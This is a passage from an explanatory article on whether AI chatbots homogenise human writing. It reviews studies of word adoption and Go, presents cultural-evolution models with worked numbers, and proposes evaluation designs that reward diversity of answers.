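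Other studies suggest the same. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that "significant" had become more common in talks at machine-learning conferences, though speakers may have used AI to write their talks. Juzek also cites a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues that found shifts towards AI-favored words in unscripted English.

The podcasts don't show where speakers picked up the words. Some may have learned them from a chatbot, and others from articles or colleagues. An episode in which the hosts joke about how often ChatGPT uses "delve" would also add to that word's count. To test direct influence, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each of several things, they randomly assigned the chatbot one of two words, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants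 described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything unusual about its vocabulary.

This is the clearest evidence that talking to a chatbot changes how people speak after the conversation ends, at least for a few minutes. People also pick up words from each other, and Yakura and colleagues say the effect is about as large in those conversations. The effect doesn't necessarily make everyone more alike. Participants whose chatbots said "mug" grew more like each other and less like those whose chatbots said "cup". Millions of people would converge only if their chatbots favored the same words.

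### Words that people drop

The use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below the level expected without ChatGPT. In the last six months of the data, it was 15% below that level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the sample from all categories, though the interval for the 35% figure runs from 7% to 57%.

Two things may have caused the reversal. OpenAI's newer models used "delve" much less, and the word became notorious as a sign of AI. If people had only stopped hearing it from chatbots, its use should have returned to normal. Instead it fell below normal, which suggests that some speakers now avoid it, although nobody asked them why. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed above their expected levels.

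Research papers show a similar rise and fall. In CHI papers, words typical of AI peaked around 2024 and then faded. Kosch and colleagues also cite work by Geng and Trotta, who found that several such words dropped sharply in early 2024, once people knew them as signs of AI, while "significant" kept rising. In written work, though, a drop doesn't prove that people changed their habits. Authors can delete "delve" from an AI draft, or use a newer model that no longer produces it. A researcher who tracks only the best-known words could therefore wrongly conclude that people had stopped using AI.

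It is harder to tell whether people are also giving up the em dash. It has become more common on the web as a whole, but heavy use by AI could hide a decline in people's own use. Avoidance could also make writing less varied if everyone drops the same words and punctuation marks.

### Changes in people and changes in text

Researchers have shown that people repeat a chatbot's words shortly after talking to it. They also have good evidence that some AI-favored words have spread into unscripted speech, and weaker evidence that people now avoid at least one of them. These findings concern individual words and don't show that speakers as a group have become more alike.

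The evidence of greater uniformity comes from published text and code that AI may have written or edited. Only one study here followed the same authors and measured how typical their writing was. It found no move towards the average, though it covered only two political forums. These studies also can't show that leaderboards caused the change, because most of them date it from ChatGPT's release, before Arena opened in 2023.

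Handwritten exams could provide a better test. Schools could compare essays of similar length that students wrote on similar questions in supervised rooms before and after 2022. AI couldn't have written or edited these essays, so if they had also become more alike, a change in the students' own habits would be much more likely.

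## Project the effect with models of cultural evolution

Most experiments on writing with AI last an hour or so, and ChatGPT has been out for only four years. To estimate how varied writing will be in twenty years, we have to make assumptions about how people pick up habits from each other. We can take these from the study of cultural evolution, which treats words, techniques and beliefs as traits that people copy, alter, and keep or drop, and uses mathematics to work out which traits spread.

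### How copying changes variety

The simplest assumption is blending inheritance, in which each learner adopts the average of several people's traits. Suppose writers' average sentence lengths have a variance of 36, and each new writer adopts the average of two writers picked at random. An average of two independent values has half the variance, so the variance falls to 18 in the next generation, then to 9, and to about 0.04 after ten generations. Darwin's critics cited this loss of variation as an objection to evolution, because natural selection needs variation.

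*Model 8*, a tutorial based on a 1985 model by Boyd and Richerson, explains why blending doesn't have to end in uniformity. People copy inaccurately, which creates new variation. If learners average $n$ people and each copy contains a random error with variance $e$, the variance changes from $V$ to

$$V' = \frac{V + e}{n}$$

The variance stops changing at $e/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of people each learner copies and $e$ is the error variance. In the tutorial's simulation, with $n = 5$ and $e = 0.5$, the variance fell from 1 to about 0.125 and stayed there. How much variety survives therefore depends on how many people each learner copies and how much new variation the errors add.

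Adults keep some of their own style rather than replacing all of it with an average. In *Models for cultural inheritance. I*, Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza (1973) used a rule that allows for this, in which a person's trait is a weighted mean of an individual value and the influence of other group members (the "group effect").

Other kinds of copying apply to choices between distinct options, such as two words for the same thing. With conformist bias, people copy the majority more often than they would if they copied someone at random. Suppose 60% of writers use "stress" and 40% use "emphasize". If each writer copies one random person, the split stays at 60/40 on average. If each writer looks at three random people and copies the majority, "stress" rises to 65% after one round and 97% after five.

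Random drift can eliminate a word that nobody dislikes. When each writer copies one random person, a rare word can disappear because, by luck, too few people copy it. Among 100 writers, the chance that two of them use different words falls by an average of 1% per round. Among a million writers, it falls by an average of a millionth. The drop depends more on the number of sources than on the number of writers, so if a million writers all copied from the same five AI answers, the chance would fall by an average of a fifth in one round.

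The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued in 1996 that people reconstruct what they see or hear and rarely copy it. Their reconstructions lean towards forms that are easy to think of or remember, which Sperber called attractors. *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (Henrich and Boyd, 2002) gives the example of sharecropping contracts in Illinois. Landowners and farmers could divide a crop in any proportion, but nearly all contracts split it either equally or two to one.

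Henrich and Boyd simulated 200 people whose ideas started spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an attractor at each end. Learners moved halfway to the attractor on their side of 0.6, and people with higher values were slightly more likely to be copied. The population quickly split into two clusters, and then the cluster at 1 slowly replaced the other.

Their simulation also shows that variance can rise while variety falls. The variance starts at 0.08 and triples to 0.24 once about 60% of people are at 0 and 40% at 1, even though only two ideas are left. A projection based on variance should therefore include a count of distinct forms.

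### A simple model of writers and AI

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published forecast. Each writer's style is a single number, such as a score for formality. In every round, the writer moves a share $c$ of the way towards the population's average and a share $a$ towards an answer from an AI model, then adds some personal novelty with variance $s$. If $x$ is the writer's style, $\bar{x}$ the average, $y$ the AI's answer and $\varepsilon$ the novelty, the new style is

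$$x' = x + c(\bar{x} - x) + a(y - x) + \varepsilon$$

Let $W$ be the variance among one AI model's answers and $B$ the variance between the average answers of the models that different writers use. If each writer always uses the same model, the long-run variance between writers is

$$V = \frac{s + a^2 W}{1 - (1 - a - c)^2} + \left(\frac{a}{a + c}\right)^2 B$$

The first term reflects the balance between loss and novelty. A share $1 - a - c$ of a writer's distance from the average remains after each round, so the variance is multiplied by the square of that share, while novelty and random differences in the AI's answers add to it. The second term arises because each writer settles at a point between the average and their own AI model.

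Set $s$ to 1 and $c$ to 0.1. Without AI, the variance settles at 5.26. The table shows what happens when $a$ is also 0.1:

| AI models | $W$ | $B$ | Variance between writers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.26 | |
| Identical, always the same answer | 0 | 0 | 2.78 | −47% |
| Identical, with varied answers | 5.26 | 0 | 2.92 | −44% |
| As different as people were, each always giving the same answer | 0 | 5.26 | 4.09 | −22% |
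| As different as people were, with varied answers | 5.26 | 5.26 | 4.24 | −19% |

Within-model diversity adds only 0.15, because when a writer gets a formal answer one day and a casual one the next, the effects mostly cancel out. A lasting difference between two AI models adds 1.32, because it pulls their users in different directions every time.

This gives a rough upper limit on the effect shared leaderboards could have. With identical, unvarying models, writers lose 2.49 of their original variance. If the models were as different from each other as people used to be, 53% of that loss would disappear. The other 47% comes from the additional pull on each writer, which would remain even if the models differed.

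The leaderboards' actual share could be much smaller. Models tend to learn some of the same favorites in pretraining, so they might be fairly similar even if nobody ranked them. If $B$ would be 1 without leaderboards and is 0 with them, leaderboards reduce the variance by 0.25, which is about a tenth of the total loss.

Market share also limits $B$. If writers divide evenly between two AI models, $B$ equals the original human variance only when the models are two standard deviations of human style apart. If 90% of writers then choose the same model and neither model changes, $B$ falls by 64%.

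### When writers behave differently

People who switch between AI models lose much of the benefit of the models' differences. Suppose the models differ as much as people did, and each always gives the same answer. If writers pick a model at random in every round, those differences act as noise, and the variance falls by 44% instead of 22%. If they pick again only once every ten rounds on average, it falls by 30%.

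The result also depends on whether AI adds to other influences or replaces them. If the AI models are identical and unvarying, the variance depends only on the total pull $a + c$. If people read chatbots' prose instead of each other's, so that $c$ falls to zero as $a$ rises to 0.1, the variance stays at 5.26, and people would converge on the AI's style no more tightly than they used to converge on each other's.

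Trying to stand out has a similar effect, since a writer who resists the average has a smaller $c$. If $c$ halves to 0.05 for every writer, the variance with identical AI models is 3.60, a fall of 32%. Competition for readers gives some people a reason to try to stand out.

In this model, the average style of people who never use AI drifts towards the AI's because they imitate people who use it, but they differ from each other as much as before. So AI could change how everyone writes while making only its users' writing more alike.

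The loss isn't permanent either. With identical, unvarying AI models, about 89% of the eventual fall happens within five rounds. If everyone stopped using AI once the variance had settled, about 65% of the loss would be reversed in five rounds. Recovery is slower because only the weaker pull towards other people is left to replace old habits. But this model allows any style to reappear through novelty, whereas in practice a rare word or an obscure literary form that nobody remembers may not come back.

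### What published models predict

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) instead assumes that each writer has a fixed preferred style, described by how often they use various linguistic features. The writer's actual style settles at a mixture of this preference and the AI's style. If the AI's share of the mixture is $\lambda$, the difference between any two writers' styles shrinks to $1 - \lambda$ of its original size. At $\lambda = 0.5$, differences halve, and the average squared difference falls to a quarter.

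They then let the AI retrain on what the simulated authors write. In their main simulation, where some authors conformed more than others, retraining lowered the final diversity. But if all the authors conform to the same degree, retraining changes which style they gather around and not how far apart they end up.

Personalized AI preserves more variety. Let $\rho$ be the weight that an AI's retraining gives to its own user's writing, with the rest going to everyone's. The difference between two authors then shrinks to

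$$\frac{1 - \lambda}{1 - \rho\lambda}$$

of its original size. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\rho = 2/3$, it shrinks by a quarter instead of a half. If each AI learns only from its own user, it doesn't shrink at all. Thejaswi and colleagues simulated 100 authors with ten features, and their measure of diversity tripled from 0.057 to 0.171 as $\rho$ rose from 0 to 1.

They also model how much authors would choose to conform. Authors gain by sounding standard, lose by abandoning their preferred style, and gain by differing from others. If the strengths of these three motives are 3, 2 and 1, each author does best by setting $\lambda$ to one half, but the group would be better off if everyone chose one third. The average squared difference between authors' styles would then be 78% larger. Authors conform too much because they ignore how their own distinctiveness helps others stand out. This resembles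 the social dilemma that Doshi and Hauser describe. If nobody values distinctiveness, the extra conformity disappears, and convergence is just useful standardization.

Text written by AI can also change AI models trained on it. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had two small open models, Llama 2 and Mistral, write 50,000 passages. They trained a fresh copy of each model on its output, had the new copy write another 50,000, and continued for ten generations.

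Rare constructions disappeared first. Guo and colleagues measured variety by entropy, which is higher when text uses many constructions at similar rates. In Llama 2's output, the rarest quarter of constructions kept 32% of its original entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted about four generations on average, while basic sentence patterns lasted nearly nine. Regular verb forms also replaced irregular ones. For example, "wrung" became "wringed" by the third generation.

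Selecting which text to train on slowed some of these changes. Irregular English verb forms declined by 43% without selection, but by only 15% when a larger model chose the best 70% of the passages. The larger model judged whether a reader could answer questions from a passage, whether the passage contradicted itself, and whether a summary preserved its meaning. This test differs from a leaderboard vote because an unusual sentence can pass it even if no reader likes it best.

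The experiment exaggerates the danger for real developers because each generation trained only on the previous generation's output, without fresh human text. In the simpler simulations of selection described earlier, keeping the old data was enough to stop a minority group from disappearing.

A third study, *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), looks at text that passes through AI repeatedly, as when one person polishes an email with AI and the recipient has it rephrased for someone else. AI models rephrased or translated 450 opening sentences from book, film and news datasets up to 50 times each. When the models always chose the most likely next word, they usually fell into a loop. Alibaba's Qwen, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With some randomness, the models kept producing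 new versions for much longer. Alternating between two prompts also increased the number of versions, though some sentences still came back.

That number describes how many forms one sentence passes through, not how much writers vary. A mathematical result in the same paper is more relevant. When two collections of text go through the same AI model with the same prompt, the rewritten collections can't be statistically easier to tell apart than the originals were, even if the rewriting adds a lot of random variety. This limit doesn't apply when each collection goes through a different model. If competition made all AI models behave identically, the limit would apply to writers using the same prompt, whichever models they chose.

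None of the three studies includes people who write with AI over time. Thejaswi and colleagues use only simulated authors and say that their settings are not estimates. Guo and colleagues start with existing text and find that the models lose rare forms along a curve that closely matches published data on human language. Geng and colleagues use human sentences only as starting points. We can learn from these studies what follows from certain assumptions, but not whether writers behave that way.

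### Why variety might recover

Variety declines steadily only if people stop producing new variants or the new ones never catch on. In the illustrative model with identical AI models, the variance of personal novelty would have to rise from 1 to 1.9 to cancel the entire loss. That is a 38% increase in its standard deviation, which is large but imaginable if people use AI to try styles they couldn't have written alone. AI could also reduce novelty if writers accepted its suggestions instead of inventing something themselves. If the variance fell to 0.8, variety would end up 58% lower instead of 47%.

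New variants can also become common after starting out rare. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) cites experiments in which people passed information along a chain and minority variants beat the majority's when they suited people's minds better. A new metaphor that is easy to remember could spread the same way, even if AI models rarely suggest it.

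Prestige can help unusual styles or hurt them. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, gives examples of both from Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In the early 1930s, talented young professionals such as Go Seigen started a wave of radically new openings, most of which were no longer played by the 1990s. In 1996, Go Seigen, by then one of the most admired players of the century, criticized an eighth move that had been growing in popularity and had a respectable record. Professionals soon stopped playing it.

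Subcultures preserve variety because their members mostly copy each other. Boyd and Richerson found that blending destroys less variation when the people someone learns from are already similar. But a shared AI can make subcultures more alike. Suppose lawyers and fan-fiction writers each have fixed conventions, and every writer is drawn equally strongly to their group's conventions and to the same AI's style. Both groups settle halfway between their conventions and the AI's style, so the distance between the groups halves. If each group instead uses an AI that follows that group's conventions, the distance stays the same.

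### What happened in Go

Go offers the best long-term evidence of how people change when they learn from AI, because detailed records of professional games date back centuries. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and professionals began training with similar programs once these were available. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. In each game, the study looked for the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in its records.

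After superhuman programs arrived, that move came earlier in the game. The quality of play also rose sharply after 66 years of little change, and novel moves improved more than familiar ones. Novelty and quality also rose among moves that differed from the one the AI rated best, so players weren't simply memorizing the programs' answers.

But novelty is different from diversity. If ten players who each have their own opening all switch to an eleventh that nobody has played before, every game is novel, but all ten players now open alike. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, found something close to this in standard patterns, the first eight moves players exchange in a corner of the board. The most popular pattern of the AI era had almost never appeared before, yet its share soon reached 18.7%. The combined share of the four most common patterns had stayed between 8%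 and 13% for about 15 years, then rose to as much as 37%.

Choi and colleagues also report the chance that two randomly chosen patterns are the same. It rose from about 0.5% to 5%, as if players had gone from 200 equally popular patterns to 20. The strongest players converged the most. By 2021, ten patterns made up 67% of those that the top tenth of players used, compared with 53% for the bottom tenth.

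Beheim reaches a milder conclusion from 118,348 Go games played between 1600 and 2024. The diversity of the first two moves fell from the mid-1980s to its lowest point in 2012, before AlphaGo, and rose moderately when superhuman AI arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace soon returned to its earlier level. Over the longer run, diversity declined as the network of players changed from many small groups to a few large ones.

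The studies measure different things, so they agree better than they seem to. Players have few sensible choices for the first two moves, and they already knew most of them. Corner patterns are longer and easier to study with a program at home, so players have more room to converge on its recommendations. Choi and colleagues found that players now spend less time on these patterns and more on later positions that they can't prepare for. Writers might likewise let AI supply a letter's standard opening and put more effort into the rest, though nobody has tested this.

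Go is also an imperfect guide to prose. A Go program rates every move by one number, the chance of winning, and a player who ignores better moves will lose more games. Writers have many goals, and no comparable number exists for rating a strange metaphor. A leaderboard gives AI developers a single number to aim for, but the people who use their models don't have to share that aim. Newer Go programs also learned by playing against themselves, without human games, so they could find ideas that people had missed, whereas language models learn mainly from text that people have written. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as a rare example of machines' discoveries shaping how people solve problems.

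### What to measure before trusting a projection

The illustrative model's result depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. With identical, unvarying AI models and the other settings unchanged, variety falls by 9% if $a$ is 0.01 and by 70% if it is 0.3. A credible projection needs at least the following:

- **The lasting pull of AI.** This is how far people's unassisted writing moves towards the AI's style, not how much AI changes the text they write with it. Yakura and colleagues found that people repeated a chatbot's words a few minutes after a game, but the effect on someone's prose a year later could be much smaller.
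- **The pull of other people.** Researchers need to know whether it weakens as people read more AI text, because the loss could then be small or even zero.
- **Personal novelty.** Writers might experiment more with AI or less, and only the new habits they keep should count.
- **The AI models' diversity.** Both $W$ and $B$ must be on the same scale as differences between people, and $B$ should reflect how many people use each model. Embedding scores for a handful of popular chatbots don't provide this.
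- **Loyalty to one model.** The same differences between AI models preserve far more variety when people stay with one than when they switch often.
- **The length of a round.** Five rounds could mean five emails or five years, and the formula for long-run variance doesn't say which.

Researchers could estimate the pulls and the novelty by extending the writing trial proposed earlier. Participants would use their assigned AI model for a year or more and write without it every few months. Comparing people who use different models would show whether each group's writing drifts towards that of its own model.

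They should measure several features of style, because a single measure can miss changes in the others. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, argues that cultural traits depend on each other, so a change in one can cause changes in others. In the Great Vowel Shift, for example, one English vowel moved into another's place and pushed it elsewhere, until the whole system had changed. If people drop a phrase because it sounds like AI, they may also change the sentences around it.

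Even good estimates could go out of date quickly. Guilbeault and colleagues argue that AI makes a culture easier to describe but harder to predict, because the same kind of system used to measure the culture is also part of it. A developer can change the style of a chatbot with a billion users in a single release, which would immediately alter $B$ and perhaps $a$. Researchers should therefore fit a projection to people's first year of writing and check it against the second, including any new releases, before using it to forecast twenty years ahead.

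## Design an evaluation that rewards variety

Anyone who builds a benchmark or leaderboard can choose to reward variety now, even though nobody yet knows how varied writing will be in twenty years. Few do this. In *NOVELTYBENCH*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) reviewed 67 benchmark papers from two recent conferences and found that over 90% judged a model by a single answer or by its best one. A model that gives everyone the same good answer gets full marks on such a test. The five steps below explain how to build a test that would give that model a lower score.

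### Step 1: Decide where variety is wanted

Ten people who ask for a joke should get different jokes, but ten people who ask for the same sum should get the same number. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight kinds and specify what may usefully differ in each:

| Kind of request | Example | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
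| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | Roll a six-sided die | The result |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors 196 has | The method |
| Open design problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
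| Creative writing | A riddle | Plot, tone, theme and so on |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | The view or suggestion |

As a check that these categories match what people notice, 22 people labeled 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers as the same or different. Half saw the category's definition, and half used their own sense of a meaningful difference. The two groups' majority labels correlated at 0.90.

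AI judges given the category also agreed well with the people who hadn't seen the definitions, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embedding similarity. In creative writing, however, the three judges' correlations were 0.67, 0.74 and 0.87, compared with 0.79 for embeddings, and each figure is based on only 15 pairs. A builder who cares about prose should have people check a sample of the judge's decisions.

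A single request can call for both sameness and variety. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The medical facts and the warnings about dangerous doses should be the same every time, but the answers should cover a broad range of treatments. Similarly, a letter of complaint must have the right order number, but the rest can vary. The builder should score the part that must stay the same separately from the part that can vary.

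Dhingra points out that one user usually wants consistent treatment, while different users should get different conversations. People behave this way too. Someone who names a best car today will probably name the same one tomorrow, but their neighbor may name another. For human writing to stay varied, different people need different answers, so each answer in the test should come from a new conversation.

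This prevents a model from scoring well by varying its answers only when it can see its earlier ones. When Zhang and colleagues showed models their own earlier answers and asked for a different one, the models roughly matched the variety of human writers. That helps a person who asks again, but it doesn't help when different people each ask once.

### Step 2: Score sets of answers

NoveltyBench, a benchmark by Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, collects ten answers to each of 1,100 requests. The researchers wrote 100 of the requests and took the rest from real ChatGPT conversations. A program then sorts the ten answers into groups. Two answers go in the same group if a user who has seen one wouldn't benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one.

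The program is a classifier trained on 1,000 pairs that the researchers had labeled by hand. It compares each new answer with a random member of each existing group, and starts a new group if it finds no match. If $c_i$ is the group of answer $i$, the first score is the number of groups among $k$ answers:

$$\text{distinct}_k = |\{c_i \mid i \in [k]\}|$$

The second score adds quality. It imagines a user who reads the answers in order and, after each one, asks for another with probability $p$, called patience. An answer earns its quality rating $u_i$, from 1 to 10, only if its idea is new. If $N$ is the set of positions at which a new idea appears, the score is

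$$\text{utility}_k = \frac{\sum_{i \in N} u_i \, p^{i-1}}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{k-1}}$$

The denominator scales the score so that ten distinct answers, each rated 10, score 10. NoveltyBench sets $p$ to 0.8.

Suppose model A gives ten versions of one idea, each rated 9. Model B gives five different ideas, each rated 7, and then repeats them. With $k = 10$ and $p = 0.8$, the denominator is 4.46. Model A scores 9 / 4.46 = 2.0, because only its first answer counts. Model B scores 7 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.410) / 4.46 = 5.3.

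| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality of an answer | 9 | 7 |
| Distinct answers | 1 | 5 |
| Utility | 2.0 | 5.3 |

A leaderboard that compares single answers would rank A first, while NoveltyBench ranks B first. Even Donahue and Raghavan's weighted winrate, which accounts for an answer's value, wouldn't detect A's repetition across answers to the same request, because it still evaluates one answer at a time.

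If users are less patient, and fewer than about 22% of them ask for a second answer ($p < 0.22$), A wins again. Choosing $p$ therefore involves a judgment about users, so the builder should publish the ranking for several values of $p$. Zhang and colleagues concede that their benchmark doesn't address how much variety users want.

The formula also gives weak answers a lot of credit. At a patience of 0.8, model B would still beat A if B's five ideas were rated only 2.7 each. Few people would prefer five bad toasts to one excellent one. A simple fix is to give no credit to answers rated below a minimum, say 5.

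The score also depends on the order of the answers. If B gave each idea twice in a row, its score would fall from 5.3 to 3.9 with the same ten answers. Since the answers come from separate conversations, their order is arbitrary, and the builder can average the score over many random orders.

The classifier also makes mistakes. It agreed with the researchers on 79 of 100 test pairs. If it wrongly separated one in five matching pairs at random, a model that repeated a single idea ten times would average about two distinct answers. In the published results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.8 and GPT-4o has 2.9, so differences near the bottom of the table may mean little. Running the classifier on ten paraphrases of one answer would show what a model with no variety scores.

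By design, NoveltyBench does not count differences in tone, length or style. That makes sense for someone looking for ideas, but the claim that human writing will become more alike is partly about style. A leaderboard for prose needs a separate set of scores for form, such as how often two answers share an opening phrase or both use a list.

### Step 3: Choose the baseline

Five distinct answers out of ten may be many or few, depending on the request. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, compare models with people who did the same task without AI. They start from "crowding", the average similarity between two answers on a scale from 0 to 1. If $\kappa_A$ is the crowding among a model's answers and $\kappa_H$ the crowding among people's, the human-relative diversity ratio is

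$$\rho = \frac{1-\kappa_A}{1-\kappa_H}$$

A ratio of 1 or more means the model's answers are at least as varied as people's. Azad and Baten tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on very short stories, unusual uses for objects, and slogans for a smartphone. All nine ratios were below 1, and the lowest was 0.179, for GPT-5.4's slogans. Their figures imply crowding of about 0.60 among the human slogans and 0.93 among GPT-5.4's, and (1 − 0.93)/(1 − 0.60) gives roughly that ratio.

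They also estimate what crowding costs a writer. The excess crowding $\Delta$ is $\kappa_A - \kappa_H$, or zero if people's answers are the more crowded. If $X$ other people use the same model, and being distinctive is worth $\gamma$ to the writer, the cost is

$$C = \gamma\left(1 - e^{-X\Delta}\right)$$

For GPT-5.4's slogans, $\Delta$ is 0.331. The writer loses 28% of the value of being distinctive when there is one other user, and 96% when there are ten. An advertiser would need a large gain in quality to justify using the model, but someone writing a private note wouldn't, because their $\gamma$ is close to zero.

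I trust the ratio more than the cost. The formula treats $\Delta$ as a chance of colliding with another writer, but for embeddings it is only a difference in similarity, and its size depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Azad and Baten rescale cosine similarity from a range of −1 to 1 to a range of 0 to 1. Without that step, $\Delta$ would double and the cost of one other user would rise from 28% to 48%, while $\rho$ would stay the same. The cost makes more sense when crowding is the share of pairs that express the same idea, since that share is a probability. Measured this way, the ratios for unusual uses were 0.72 for Claude, 0.87 for GPT-5.4 and 0.94 for Gemini. This puts Claude much closer to human variety than its embedding-based ratio of 0.31.

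The method is easy to run because it doesn't require an experiment in which people write with AI. But without one, it can only measure the risk that people's writing will become more alike, not whether it does. In Jo and Raghavan's study, participants restored much of the variety that the chatbot's drafts lacked, which a test of the drafts alone would have missed.

A human baseline can also be too easy or too hard to beat. Eight of NoveltyBench's researchers wrote its baseline answers. They all worked or studied at the same institution, so their answers probably varied less than the public's would. Azad and Baten used 87 stories from Reddit, 3,047 ideas from 109 people and 659 slogans from 95 people. Their slogan writers had three minutes and a limit of six words, and a model should face the same word limit. People who write answers for a new baseline need supervision, or some of the "human"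 answers will come from chatbots.

#### Credit what a model adds

Even a model with a ratio of 1 can make writing more uniform if every other model offers the same range of ideas. Suppose ten models each use five metaphors for time equally often. The public gets five metaphors if all the models use the same ones and fifty if no two models share any, but each model's score is the same in both cases.

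An early test of pooling suggests that overlap is a problem. *Growing a Tail* (2024) pooled 180 answers from six models to one question and found only ten different people named. On another question, with prompts that asked for variety and a higher temperature, the pooled answers named about 60 different television series, so models can overlap less than they do by default.

A leaderboard could score this directly. For each request, pool the answers of all existing models and call the pool $S$. Let $Q_g(S)$ be the highest quality rating of any answer in the pool that expresses idea $g$, or zero if no answer does. The added value of a new model $m$ is

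$$\text{added}(m) = \sum_g \left[\, Q_g(S \cup m) - Q_g(S) \,\right]$$

Suppose the pool already has a river metaphor rated 8 and a thief metaphor rated 7. A new model that repeats these without improving on them adds nothing. One that writes a river metaphor rated 9 adds 1 point, while one that writes a mediocre river metaphor and an echo metaphor rated 6 adds 6 points.

This proposal needs two safeguards beyond the minimum rating from step 2. First, new answers from an old model will sometimes contain a new idea by luck, so the builder should subtract what the same number of extra answers from existing models would have added. Second, the builder should compare each model only with models released before it. Otherwise, if two new models introduced the same idea, neither would get credit for it, and a developer could lose credit for an idea because others had copied it.

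Haghtalab and colleagues have published a rule with a similar aim that uses votes. They call a list of the top $k$ models locally stable unless more than $1/k$ of users prefer the same unlisted model to every model on the list. In their example of a divided population, 40% of users prefer model *f* to all of the top three. That is more than a third, so the list is not locally stable, and this is a reason to include *f*. The rule gives no such reason to include a copy of a listed model, because nobody prefers the copy to the original.

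They tested this on simulated users whose tastes they based on Arena's rankings for 20 kinds of request. The Bradley–Terry ranking broke the rule for the top four and top five when users' tastes formed tight clusters, but their own methods never broke it. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker. For a full ranking, it allows up to 64 times the $1/k$ limit, so it rules out nothing in a list of 64 models or fewer. Their methods also have to choose which models each user compares next, so Arena couldn't simply apply them to its stored votes.

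### Step 4: Decide whose judgment counts

An overall ranking gives the most weight to whoever votes most. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted 135,634 Arena votes by topic and found that about 30% concerned programming and related subjects. More than a thousand requests were just a greeting, and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those. Voters asked 205 times how many r's are in "strawberry".

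Rankings differed a lot by topic. The ranking for data processing had a correlation of only 0.60 with the overall ranking. No Claude model was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. Jung and colleagues built an interface that lets people choose and weight the topics they care about and see the ranking change. A publisher could give creative writing most of the weight and ignore code.

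*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) does something similar automatically, for example by building a ranking from the mix of requests in one person's chat history. Both approaches give developers more than one target. But they adapt to what people ask about, not to what they like. If 60% of people who request stories want a happy ending, a ranking for stories still favors happy endings.

To capture differences in taste, a leaderboard has to publish separate results for groups of users. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* proposes a small portfolio of rankings in place of one. Each ranking needs enough votes. With 400 votes between two evenly matched models, the margin of error is about 34 rating points in either direction, more than half the gap that Hays and colleagues reported between first and 20th place on Arena. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 4,600 votes. Dividing users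 into dozens of groups would mostly produce noise, so it is better to start with a few large groups, such as speakers of the same language.

#### Show voters answers that differ

Voting can reveal differences in people's preferences only if the answers they compare differ in those respects. If 40% of voters prefer plain prose but every pair they see consists of two bulleted lists, their votes won't show that preference. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) addresses this with negatively correlated sampling, in which choosing one answer for a comparison makes similar answers less likely to be chosen.

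The paper used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset that keeps each person's preferences separate instead of averaging them. The dataset includes French, Italian, Hindi and Portuguese, which earlier preference datasets covered poorly. A voting site could use the same method for some of its matches, but it would have to record how it chose them, because a Bradley–Terry rating assumes the choice of comparisons doesn't bias the result.

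#### Keep near-copies from swaying the result

Copies can distort a leaderboard even when all voters have the same taste. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one developer enters five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%, because it has five chances to score highest by luck. In simulations that Hays and colleagues based on Arena's ratings, some models climbed seven or more places with a single copy.

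Their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, asks developers to rank their own models in advance. No model may then score higher than one its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer submits two copies of the same model and ranks copy 1 first, but by chance copy 1 gets 1,480 points and copy 2 gets 1,500. Copy 2's score is lowered to 1,480. Since copy 2 can never score higher than copy 1, submitting it doesn't improve the developer's best result.

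Developers could still misreport which of their models is better. A developer that cares most about the ranking of downloadable models might put its downloadable model first, even if its closed model is better, so that an unlucky result for the closed model doesn't hurt the downloadable one. Hays and colleagues show that applying the rule separately within each ranking removes this motive. The rule does nothing about a developer that imitates a rival's style, because the rule compares only models from the same company.

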